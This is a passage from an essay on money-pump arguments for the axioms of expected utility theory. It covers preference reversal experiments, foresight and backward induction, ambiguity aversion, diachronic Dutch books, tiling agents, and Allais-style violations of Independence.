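The number of trades matters too. Suppose an exploiter makes you an endless series of offers, each adding a little more money. You may stop whenever you like and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer you must give it all back and pay a fee. If you prefer more money to less, you will prefer accepting each offer to stopping just before it, yet accepting them all leaves you worse off than when you began. Critics say this shows that money pumps prove too much. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require you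 to accept every offer, because anyone who foresaw doing so would refuse the first. Still, wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. He therefore can't treat missing a free gain as a sign of irrationality, and has to argue from cases where you pay for what you could have kept.

A would-be exploiter must also be able to rely on the victim to make every trade. Suppose you have no ranking between an apple and an orange, and still have none if the apple costs you a cent. You might swap your apple for the orange and then pay a cent to get the apple back. But you might just as well keep the orange, and then the exploiter makes no money. Gustafsson thinks this simple pump is an implausible way to make money, and his main argument for Completeness uses a more elaborate one. The possibility of the loss may still count against your preferences, even though an exploiter couldn't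 rely on profiting from them this way.

### What is it worth to be unexploitable?

The predictive version depends on how frequent and how large the losses would be. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks whether they would be enough to make highly capable AI systems satisfy the axioms. The case for expecting this is that developers try to make systems competent, the most competent ones survive in the market, and AI helps to build their successors. Being exploitable makes a system less competent, so this process should remove exploitability. Bales agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it would remove exploitability completely.

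Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the devoted democrat's, even though companies are under heavy pressure to decide well. Democracies compete with other states even when one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z and a third prefers Z to X. Either the losses are small or these arrangements have advantages that make up for them. Bales treats these cases as only suggestive. A board is not a single mind, and it can limit the damage by controlling which motions come to a vote, but the example does show that an organisation can be exploitable in principle and still prosper.

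Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Some psychologists have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, possibly because a mind that notices more has more preferences to keep consistent. The dean's candidate had cyclic preferences because of caring about both prestige and salary, and someone who cared only about salary could not have had that cycle.

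Bales then weighs the benefits of immunity against its drawbacks. Immunity to hypothetical exploiters has no value. A real exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the goods to trade. Events can also lead an agent round a cycle with no exploiter involved, but guarding against the cycles likely to arise naturally requires much less than satisfying the axioms everywhere. And an exploiter who can't money-pump an agent because it satisfies the axioms can still try threats, lies or a better understanding of the stock market.

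Making an AI system's preferences consistent takes computing power, as well as effort that could have gone into, say, teaching the system about financial markets. There is another drawback when a system with circular preferences trains its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it makes the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C, so from its point of view the successor is spending resources to make things worse.

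Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, though nobody has measured either. This leaves a weaker prediction, that capable systems will come closer to expected utility maximisation than they otherwise would, mostly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Since developers apply most of their effort during training, one might expect a system to be most consistent in situations that resemble its training. Bales notes that the benefits of immunity could be greater for an AI system, because an adversary with access to its source code might find its exploitable preferences much more easily than anyone can find a human's.

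The pressure is weakest for Continuity. An agent that violates Continuity might prefer A to B and B to C, but never accept any risk of C for the sake of A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same to remove a risk of 1%, 0.01% or less. Each penny buys the agent a lower risk of C, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, though paying looks foolish when the risk is minute. Bales imagines an AI system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler who promised it an infinite benefit for £100 would still have to convince it that the £100 had no better use.

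### Does the agent have its own reason to change?

An agent thinking of reforming itself also faces the problem of the successor. Suppose a cyclist is indifferent between a lock and $10, and also between the same lock and $20. He buys the lock for $20, sells it for $10 and is $10 poorer, although neither exchange made him worse off by his own valuations. If he follows those valuations through, he is in effect indifferent between any two sums of money, and so between any amounts of anything he would buy with it. Why should he treat the missing $10 as the mistake, rather than the judgement that each exchange was fair? He can argue equally well from his own valuations that he should become more consistent or less consistent.

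The obvious answer is that real people with slightly inconsistent preferences hold some of them more firmly than others. The cyclist would say that he minds losing $10, and he is probably surer of that than of either price for the lock. If so, he has a reason of his own to revise a price. But this answer depends on how firmly he holds each attitude, which the axioms don't cover, and it doesn't tell him which price to change. Someone who was surer of the prices than of the value of money would have no such reason. Gustafsson can still call that person irrational, because he holds that rationality requires not knowingly paying for what one could have kept, but the person may not change as a result.

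The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which a male college student chose between two bets. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise he lost 100. He chose B over A three times, but valued A at 550 points and B at only 400. Lichtenstein, who was interviewing him, then sold him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, and bought B back for 401, which left him with neither bet and 149 fewer points than before the trades.

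The student saw the trick at once and said he might change something. But he said that lowering his price for A below 400 would be "Just to make myself look rational", because A was worth more than that to him. He also wouldn't be happier playing A than B. By the end of the interview he fully understood the pump but still hadn't found a preference he wanted to give up.

### Experiments with real losses

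Psychologists call this pattern, in which people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, preference reversal. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, report that choices and prices disagreed in 22% to 54% of cases across replications of the original experiment. Paying people according to the results lowers the rate only slightly, from 41% to 36% in the pooled data, but it changes the kind of mistakes people make. With such payments, the data generally fit random slips by people with stable preferences, whereas without them the mistakes run too heavily in one direction for that explanation to work.

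Not all reversals involve circular preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only 10% of the 620 reversals they could classify this way involved circular choices, according to Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003). In about two-thirds, people had priced the long shot above a sum that they then chose over it. Circular choices also appeared in four other experiments that Braga describes, in which 576 people chose between pairs drawn from sets of three options. About 17% of the sets of choices formed a cycle.

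Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, turned reversals into actual losses. People chose between the bets in six pairs and priced every bet, then repeated both tasks. In one condition, the experimenters took each person through a round of trades for every reversal. If someone chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenters sold them the long shot for $5, exchanged it for the safer bet and bought that back for $3. The person lost $2, which came out of their initial stake of $7. Braga gives the results, where the size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices.

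| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average size, first run | Average size, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third among those who had lost money and by about a ninth among the others. Braga concludes that being pumped makes people less inconsistent. But the pumped group began with more reversals, and in the second run the two groups had almost the same number. The groups differed more clearly in the size of the remaining reversals, each of which would have cost the pumped group about half as much.

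Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got a much stronger effect by using only the money pump. Their 83 subjects knew that they would have to make any trade their stated preferences and prices implied. Anyone who reversed lost money at once and faced the same pair again until their answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they stopped after losing money an average of 1.7 times. Five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third.

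So people can learn quickly when the loss is immediate and its cause is plain. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe later experiments in which the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In one version, hypothetical examples of money pumps were enough to teach it, without any real losses. People mainly learned to put lower prices on long shots. That is enough to stop the losses, but the student could have lowered his price for the long shot without changing his mind about either bet.

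Loomes and his co-authors doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from these results. They argue that open money pumping outside the laboratory occurs mostly in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. In repeated markets with no money pump, they found that practice narrowed the gap between people's buying and selling prices for the same thing, but preference reversals did not fade in the same way.

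Their account of how markets discipline people helps explain why inconsistency can last. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to someone who carelessly bids $8 in an auction where the price depends on other people's bids. If the price turns out to be $10, she doesn't get the mug and loses nothing. If it is $4, she gets a bargain. She overpays only if the price is between $5 and $8. An agent might keep making many such mistakes through a long career of trading because the prices at which they would cost it money never come up.

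### Overpaying at the supermarket

Shoppers can lose money through inconsistency even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, here called bread and milk. In the first week bread costs $1 and milk $2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cartons of milk for $5. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys two loaves and one carton, again for $5. If she had bought the baskets in the opposite order, each would have cost $4. An arbitrageur who knew her plans could buy the cheaper basket each week, sell her the one she wanted, and end up $2 richer with the same stock as before. Even without an arbitrageur, the shopper pays $2 more than she needed to for the same groceries, assuming she doesn't mind which week she gets them.

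For a longer record, let p(t) be the prices in week t and x(t) the basket she buys. The arbitrageur buys the same baskets in a different order, given by a reshuffling s of the weeks, so that he buys x(s(t)) in week t. His profit is the sum over all weeks of p(t) · (x(t) − x(s(t))), where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. Lanier and his co-authors prove that the largest possible profit equals the smallest amount the shopper could have overpaid, across all well-behaved utility functions. If no reshuffling yields a profit, there is a utility function U for which every basket she bought maximises U(x) minus its cost.

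An earlier money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum applied to supermarket purchases in 2011, is the average amount an arbitrageur could extract across the possible trading cycles. It counts only violations of a weaker consistency condition, so it gives lower figures than the total Lanier's group uses. Both measures show how much a shopper could lose, but not that anyone learned from the losses to shop differently.

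Exploiting such a shopper takes little knowledge. Lanier and colleagues show that if prices and purchases keep following the same statistical pattern, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket comes up can, in the long run, earn as much per week as one who foresees everything. But there may be nothing wrong with the shopper's preferences. Someone who maximises an ordinary utility function using last week's prices can make exactly the purchases in the bread-and-milk example. She could save the $2 by checking the current prices, without changing her preferences.

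## Must the agent trust its own future choices?

The shopper could have saved her $2 by checking this week's prices. The candidate in the dean's office could also do better by thinking about the later offers before answering the first. But the candidate would then have to predict how they will respond when those offers arrive, and people often get such predictions wrong.

### Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers

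Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling a series of choices. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she will make. A naive chooser looks at all the plans open to her, picks one whose result she likes, and takes the first step without asking whether she will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she would do at each later point and takes that into account now.

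Suppose a gym sells day passes and annual memberships. The naive chooser buys the membership in January because going three times a week for a year is the best plan available. The sophisticated chooser buys a day pass because she stopped going last year and expects to stop again. The myopic chooser considers only whether she feels like exercising this afternoon.

The candidate has been myopic so far, and being naive would not help. A naive candidate has to pick a favourite among the possible results (A, B, C and a soured A), but for each of these there is another the candidate prefers. Gustafsson therefore tries a more lenient rule, which excludes an option only if some available alternative is preferred both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. This excludes the soured A, because plain A is preferred both to it and to B, the only result the soured A is preferred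 to. The other three remain permissible, so the candidate may plan to get B and accept the first two swaps. When the dean then offers the soured A for B, plain A is no longer available, so the rule no longer excludes the soured A. The candidate takes it and ends up with a result they consider worse than plain A.

### How foresight stops the dean

A sophisticated candidate uses backward induction, reasoning from the last choice back to the first. Suppose the candidate knows all three offers in advance, the dean charges only for the last swap, and a refusal ends the meeting.

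1. At the third offer, the candidate would hold B and could pay to swap it for A. They prefer the soured A to B, so they would pay.
2. At the second offer, they would hold C. Swapping it for B would lead to the soured A, and refusing would leave them with C. They prefer C, so they would refuse.
3. At the first offer, they hold A. Accepting gives them C, which they would then keep. They prefer C to A, so they accept.

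The candidate takes the first trade, refuses the second and leaves with contract C, having paid nothing. Their preferences are as circular as ever.

This defence works for any number of contracts and any number of rounds, provided that a refusal ends the trading. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* explains that a sophisticated chooser correctly foresees where the first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that result to what she already has. She may refuse to trade at all, but she can't end up with something she likes less than what she started with. Rabinowicz defended this conclusion in 1995, and many others accepted it, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that gets round it.

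### An exploiter who comes back

In the new pump, if the candidate refuses, the dean makes the same offer again at the next stage. There are three stages in all.

At the last stage, the candidate will accept whatever the dean offers, because they prefer it to what they hold and nothing comes after it. At the second stage, if they accepted the first offer, they hold C and the dean is offering B. Accepting would lead to the soured A at the last stage. Refusing would leave them with B, because the dean would offer it again and they would then accept. They prefer the soured A, so they accept now. If they refused the first offer, they still hold A and the dean is offering C again. Accepting would lead to B and refusing would lead to C. They prefer B, so they accept.

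At the first stage, accepting therefore leads to the soured A, and refusing leads to B. The candidate prefers the soured A, so they accept and go on to make all three trades. They end up with a worse version of the contract they started with, even though they foresaw every trade.

The argument is weakest in its prediction of what happens after the agent refuses the first offer. If the reasoning is right, that refusal is irrational. An agent who reaches the second stage still holding A has therefore just made a mistake, and has some reason to doubt that they will choose well at the third. But the argument assumes that they are still as confident in their future choices as they were before the mistake.

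Gustafsson shows how such doubts could block the pump. Suppose the candidate expects to choose badly and end up with C if they accept the first offer, but to choose well and end up with B if they refuse it. They prefer B to C, so they refuse. Accepting would be irrational, so the bad choices they fear would come only after an irrational one. The candidate can therefore distrust themselves and still choose rationally at every point they actually reach. To rule out this distrust, a defender would have to say that rationality requires people to keep trusting themselves even after they have chosen irrationally.

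Rabinowicz answered that, in short pumps, an agent that starts out firmly convinced of its own rationality can explain away one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. That seems true of some agents, but it makes the argument depend on how confident the agent was to begin with.

### The Upfront Money Pump, node by node

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids the problem by using the Upfront Money Pump. An agent holding A is offered a soured A, then B, then C, until it accepts one. Backward induction gives the following result at the three choice points, or nodes.

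| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept |
| Second | B | C, by accepting the third offer | Accept |
| First | Soured A | B, by accepting the second offer | Accept |

Every choice in the last column ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem with this feature "BI-terminating", where BI stands for backward induction.

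This feature lets them use a much weaker assumption about trust. They assume only that, at points the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, it chooses rationally and trusts itself to do so at other such points. They assume nothing about what it would do or expect after an irrational choice.

Suppose the agent could rationally refuse both the first offer and the second. It would then reach the third offer without having made a mistake, so it would choose rationally there and take C. At the second offer it would foresee this, and since it prefers B to C, refusing B would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so at least one of the two refusals must be irrational.

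Now suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then the second refusal must be the irrational one, so an agent that reached the second offer would accept B. It would also foresee this at the first offer. Since it prefers the soured A to B, refusing the first offer is irrational after all, and the only choice left is to accept it.

Suppose an agent plans to refuse the first two offers because it expects to mistakenly refuse C at the third, which would leave it with A for free. Given that expectation, refusing the first two offers would be rational. But then it would reach the third offer without having made a mistake, and by assumption it would choose rationally there and take C, so having the expectation would make it false. In the pump with repeated offers, by contrast, the candidate's fear of later mistakes was consistent, because those mistakes came only after an irrational choice.

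Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also address the objection that accepting the first offer is irrational, which would leave the agent with no rational choice. They reply that nothing in their assumptions implies that accepting is irrational. An agent that expects to end up with B if it refuses has a good reason to accept, given its preferences.

Other philosophers have tried to do without backward induction. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty gives the agent one unit each of A, B and C, then offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A at a small charge. The agent prefers to make each swap whatever it does about the others, so it apparently doesn't need to predict anything. If it makes all three, it ends up with the same goods and less money.

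Dougherty's argument works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's liking for another unit doesn't depend on how many it already has. People don't want two professorships in the way they want two bags of rice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also point out that Dougherty still has to assume that making one swap won't affect how the agent responds to the next. An agent that had become irrational might refuse a later swap because it preferred to accept it.

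### A pump against fear of unknown odds

The same weak assumption about trust supports a newer argument about people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Expected utility theory, as defined so far, applies to prospects with given probabilities. In many real choices the probabilities aren't given, and the theory then requires the agent to act on probabilities of its own.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg (1961). Someone will draw a ball from each of two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red and half are black. The second urn also contains red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. Suppose you would rather have $100 if the ball from the first urn is red than $100 if the ball from the second is red, and you also prefer the first urn when the winning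 color is black.

No ordinary probabilities fit these preferences. The preference about red implies that you think the second ball has less than a 50% chance of being red, and the preference about black implies that you think it has less than a 50% chance of being black. But the ball must be either red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. People with such preferences are ambiguity-averse. Ellsberg sympathised with them and denied that they were "throwing away utility".

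Elga and Gustafsson try to show that they are. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive both before and after it learns something. They also assume Learning Elimination, the premise that once you learn that something is true, your preferences between two gambles should depend only on what they pay in the cases that remain possible. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500, and you learn that it drew either 5 or 18. To compare two tickets, you now need to know only what each pays on 5 and 18.

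Call the four tickets known-red, known-black, unknown-red and unknown-black. You prefer known-red to unknown-red and known-black to unknown-black. Suppose a referee will announce whether the two balls have the same colour.

If they have the same colour, known-red and unknown-red pay in the same remaining cases, so you will be indifferent between them. The same goes for the two black tickets.

If they have different colours, known-red pays exactly when unknown-black does, and unknown-red pays exactly when known-black does. You will then compare the red tickets in one of two ways.

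- You will like unknown-red at least as much as known-red. In that case, your original preference for known-red will disappear whatever the referee says.
- You will still prefer known-red to unknown-red. You must then also prefer unknown-black to known-black, since these tickets now pay in the same cases. In that case, your original preference for known-black will disappear whatever the referee says.

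Either way, you now prefer one ticket to another but can foresee that you will lose or reverse that preference, whatever is announced. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal and use it to construct a money pump.

Suppose the reversal concerns the red tickets, and you hold a known-red ticket that carries a one-cent fee. You can either pay another cent now to keep the ticket and hear nothing, or listen to the announcement and then decide whether to swap your ticket for unknown-red, which carries no fee. After either announcement, you will like unknown-red at least as much as known-red without a fee, so you will prefer it to your ticket and swap. But now you prefer known-red with a two-cent fee to unknown-red, assuming you would pay more than two cents to avoid the unknown urn. So you pay the extra cent to avoid hearing the announcement, even though you could have listened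 for free, refused to swap and kept your ticket with its one-cent fee.

This problem is also BI-terminating, so the argument doesn't require the agent to trust itself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson add a version for myopic and naive choosers. The agent starts with unknown-red and a small bonus, trades both for a slightly soured known-red, and after the announcement trades back to unknown-red without the bonus.

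The argument doesn't apply to someone who uses ambiguity only to break exact ties. Like the trader who put money strictly before bicycles, this person wouldn't pay any fee, however small, to get the option they prefer. Elga and Gustafsson don't count such a person as ambiguity-averse.

How much Learning Elimination assumes matters because ambiguity-averse people already reject a similar-looking principle of Savage's. Under Savage's principle, an agent's preference between two gambles shouldn't depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same, even before the agent learns anything. Ellsberg designed his examples to make people doubt this. Learning Elimination applies only after the agent has ruled those cases out, and it is compatible with many theories that permit ambiguity aversion. But a resolute chooser, who carries out the plan that looked best at the start, could listen to the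 announcement and keep known-red.

Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that being open to a pump does not by itself show that an agent is irrational. The argument would also have to show that agents without ambiguity aversion can avoid such pumps, and answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

### Paying for protection against yourself

So far the agents have had stable preferences or have changed them only on learning something. Many people distrust themselves for a more ordinary reason. Suppose a dieter at work prefers not to eat the biscuits on her desk, but expects to eat them by four o'clock anyway, so she pays a colleague $5 to take them away. She has paid for something she could apparently have had for free by leaving the biscuits alone. Yet her preferences when she pays may satisfy all four axioms.

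The dieter comes from Salamon's list in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. Her $5 loss is no evidence against her preferences, because she would avoid it by having better self-control, not by changing her preferences to fit the axioms better. Gustafsson therefore has to exclude cases like hers by assuming that the agent will stay rational.

Salamon doubts that a mind able to rewrite itself would escape this problem, though she calls this a tentative guess. She argues in the comments that thinking is useful because it leads to things the thinker didn't expect, and some of these might destabilise the thinker's goals. Even a powerful artificial mind might be unable to anticipate enough of its discoveries to prevent this, or the precautions might take too many resources.

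### Betting against your future opinions

Philosophers have studied the same kind of self-distrust in the case of belief. Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection says that your present beliefs should defer to your future ones. If P is your probability now and P′ is your probability tomorrow, then for any claim H and any number k you think you might assign to it,

P(H, given that P′(H) = k) = k.

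Suppose a chemist thinks her new drug probably works, but she is meeting a very persuasive rival this evening. She thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that by tomorrow he will have persuaded her to lower her probability that the drug works to 1/2. She also thinks that if he does, he will have misled her, and the real chance that the drug works will still be 3/4. She violates Reflection, which requires her to assign the drug a probability of 1/2 now, on the supposition that she will assign it 1/2 tomorrow.

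Van Fraassen proved that anyone who violates the principle is open to a diachronic Dutch book, one whose bets are made at different times. Rabinowicz works through an example from the philosopher David Christensen, with numbers that fit the chemist's case. A bookmaker sells her two bets today that she now considers fair.

- For 1 unit, she gets a bet that pays 5 if her probability tomorrow is 1/2.
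- For 15 units, she gets a bet that pays 20 if the drug works. If her probability tomorrow isn't 1/2, the bookmaker cancels this bet and refunds her money.

Tomorrow, if her probability is 1/2, he offers to buy the second bet back for 10. By then she will consider this a fair price.

| | Her probability falls to 1/2 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +4 | −1 |
| Second bet, bought and sold back | −5 | 0 |
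| Total | −1 | −1 |

She loses 1 unit whatever happens. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed how the bookmaker can get her to accept today's bets even though she can see what he is planning. Suppose the bookmaker will offer her 10 units tomorrow for a bet on the drug whether or not she bets today, and he adds a tiny bonus to every bet she accepts. Accepting today's bets then leaves her slightly better off on average than refusing them, whatever she does tomorrow, so she accepts them knowing that she will lose.

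She now values at 15 the bet that she might sell tomorrow for 10. There is a 1 in 5 chance that she will sell it, so she expects to lose 1 unit on average. Today's bets are fair, so they only turn that average loss into a certain one. The loss comes from the price she expects to accept tomorrow, which she now considers too low. She could protect herself by deciding today to believe whatever her rival will make her believe, but it would be strange to call that rational.

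### Can two people be exploited without either being irrational?

Christensen compared the chemist's situation to a marriage to argue that such a loss doesn't prove anyone irrational. Suppose the person with the sceptical opinion is the chemist's husband, and the couple share a bank account. She thinks that if he gives the drug a probability of 1/2, the right figure is 3/4. The bookmaker can sell her the first two bets and buy the third from him, and the couple are sure to lose 1 unit. But spouses can disagree without either being irrational, and the same seems to apply when the chemist expects her own future self to be wrong.

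Rabinowicz extends the comparison to money pumps. Suppose a wife prefers a sofa to a piano and a piano to a table, while her husband prefers a table to a sofa. Although neither spouse has circular preferences, a dealer can charge them a fee for each of three swaps: the wife trades the couple's piano for a sofa, the husband trades the sofa for a table, and the wife trades the table for the original piano.

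The comparison works well for the chemist, who expects her judgement to get worse, but less well for the dean's candidate, who expects to want exactly the same things at every offer. Rabinowicz acknowledges this difference. The candidate is more like a couple who agree about everything and still lose money, whose losses are harder to blame on disagreement.

The person choosing between urns is an intermediate case. They prefer one ticket before the announcement but not afterwards, so a defender of ambiguity aversion might say that their earlier and later selves disagree, like the spouses. That defence is less convincing here than it was for the chemist, because nobody has misled the later self. It has learned one true fact and responded to it, and the earlier self could have predicted the response from its own attitude to ambiguity.

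### Deciding one thing at a time

In all these cases the agent decides on each offer separately. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that this makes exploitation possible. An agent that can do the arithmetic and prefers to be better off would never choose a package of trades certain to leave it worse off than refusing them all. It loses only if it is "disunified", meaning that it decides on the trades one by one.

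On this view, money pumps support conditional advice. If an agent is going to make its decisions one at a time, it should have preferences that satisfy the constraints, because they protect it from the losses that come from deciding that way. An agent that could settle a whole series of choices at the start wouldn't need the protection.

The condition applies to most of us most of the time. Considering every future choice together is complicated, and people may not have enough self-control to carry out the resulting plan. Offers made at the same moment are much easier to consider together, so Rabinowicz finds the advice more compelling when the offers are spread over time. Deciding everything at once also helps the candidate only if there is some contract they would choose from all three. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if there is such an option and "vicious" if there isn't, in which case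 the agent has no good plan to settle on.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that because agents choose one step at a time, an agent at the first offer can only predict what it will do at the third, not decide it. In his view, refusing every offer and keeping A was therefore never one of the agent's options, so it can't have been irrational to pass it up. Levi compared the loss to a tax on people with circular preferences. Changing your preferences to avoid a tax may be convenient, but he thought it resembled the fox in the fable deciding that the grapes were sour.

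Rabinowicz replies with a slightly different example, in which the agent could settle the whole series at the start but never does. Refusing everything is then one of the agent's options, and would leave it better off. This answers Levi for agents that can settle the series in advance, but many agents can't.

Gustafsson's answer also covers the others. He agrees that the agent is rational to accept the soured A at the first offer, but he faults the agent's preferences, because they are why it can't rely on itself to keep A. Without the circular preferences, the candidate could have kept contract A without loss. The dieter's case is different because her preferences are fine, and her problem is that she expects to stop acting on them.

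### Can an agent prove that its successor is trustworthy?

An agent that can build a new version of itself has to decide whether to trust the new version. That version may build another, and so on, a process researchers call "tiling". According to *tiling agents*, a reference page on the rationality forum LessWrong, an agent that works by formal logic could trust its successors if it could prove that everything they conclude will be true. The difficulty of proving this, which arises from a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem, is known as the Löbian obstacle.

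Suppose an agent acts only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check in advance everything the successor will do, so it looks for a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. To get that guarantee, the agent would have to prove from its axioms that whatever those same axioms prove about safety is true.

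Löb's theorem implies that any proof system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. So the agent can get this assurance for an action it has already proved safe, but not for all the actions it hasn't yet examined. If its system did prove the general guarantee, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could instead give its successor weaker axioms, which it may be able to prove trustworthy. But the successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

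There are partial ways round this. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program approves a successor if it can prove the weaker claim that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. Any program passes this test when compared with itself, so it can approve an exact copy without first proving that its axioms are sound. Another approach is to give up certainty. A researcher commenting under *seeking collaborators* reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, is one way to make sense of trust without certainty.

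The obstacle doesn't protect an agent from the Upfront Money Pump. To predict its choice at the third offer, the agent only has to apply its own decision rule to C and A, which may take a single step. It doesn't need a guarantee about everything its axioms could prove. It would need something closer to that guarantee if it were handing control to a successor that would face unforeseen offers.

### How much trust is enough?

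The Upfront Money Pump works only if the agent has some trust in its own future choices. Suppose the agent is certain that at the third offer it will freeze and keep A, even if it has made no mistakes up to then. It will refuse B at the second offer, because it prefers A to B, and refuse the soured A at the first, so it keeps A without paying. An agent with circular preferences can therefore avoid the pump if it has good reason to believe that it will later fail to act on those preferences.

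If the agent thinks it might freeze but probably won't, refusing the second offer gives it a gamble between C and A. Its preferences among the three sure options don't determine how it ranks that gamble against B. If it still prefers B when the chance of freezing is small, the money pump works even if the agent doesn't fully trust its future choices.

This weak form of self-trust is enough for the normative version of the argument, which requires only one possible situation in which an agent who has it pays. On Gustafsson's view, an agent with the same preferences who escapes the pump because it distrusts its future choices is no more rational. The Upfront Money Pump therefore still works, as does the pump against ambiguity aversion for anyone who accepts Learning Elimination. The pump with repeated offers doesn't, because it requires the agent to trust itself even after it has chosen wrongly.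 The Dutch book for Reflection requires no self-trust, but the chemist has a good excuse for her loss, because she distrusts the opinion she will have tomorrow.

The predictive version is harder to defend because it concerns agents that actually exist. An agent that often loses money through lapses of control has a reason to pay for safeguards such as locks, deadlines and colleagues who remove temptations. These safeguards might make the agent much harder to exploit without changing its preferences.

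## May the agent be guided by earlier plans and refused offers?

Locks, deadlines and helpful colleagues protect an agent from its later choices by taking options away. It might be easier for the agent to make a plan and stick to it. The candidate could decide beforehand to end up with contract A, and then turn down everything the dean offers because that was the plan.

A decision tree maps the whole series of choices, with a branch for each option and each chance event. The money pumps rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that whether an option is rational depends only on the branches the agent can still reach. This rules out being guided by earlier plans and refused offers.

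The premise matters most in the arguments for Independence and Completeness, because an agent that violates only one of these axioms usually has a good plan and could avoid every loss by carrying it out. An agent with circular preferences may have no good plan.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to Independence in 1953. Gustafsson (2020) sets out a version in dollars in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. Each column below shows what the four options pay in one range of cases, with the probability of that range at the top.

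| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, because they don't want to risk a sure million. They also prefer option 4 to option 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and $5 million is a much bigger prize. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. If u($0) = 0, preferring option 1 to option 2 requires

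u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89 × u($1M),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M). Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires exactly the reverse.

Suppose a game-show contestant makes both Allais choices and would also rather have $1 million for sure than a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The Allais choices don't commit her to this further preference, as Gustafsson points out, but it is natural for somebody who values certainty. Yet she prefers an 11% chance of that gamble, which comes to a 10% chance of $5 million, to an 11% chance of $1 million, so her preferences directly violate Independence.

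### Paying to cancel an offer

The contestant holds a ticket for the show's wheel. There is an 11% chance that the wheel stops on green. If it does, she gets a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise she gets nothing. The host explains that if the wheel stops on green, he will offer her $1 million in cash to give up the gamble. Before the spin, he also offers to cancel that later offer for a $1 fee.

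She reasons backwards. If the wheel stopped on green, she would take the cash, because she prefers a sure million to the gamble. Keeping her dollar therefore leaves her with an 11% chance of $1 million. Paying leaves her with a 10% chance of $5 million, less the dollar. She prefers that, so she pays. But she could have kept the same 10% chance for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the cash. Whatever the outcome of the wheel and the gamble, she is $1 poorer than she would have been on that plan.

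This is the pump that Gustafsson uses against violations of Independence, with Allais's numbers filled in. The prediction that she will take the cash relies on separability. Once the wheel has stopped on green, she no longer faces the 89% chance of nothing and is choosing only between a million and a gamble. If she could rationally keep the gamble because it was part of the better plan, she would have no reason to pay.

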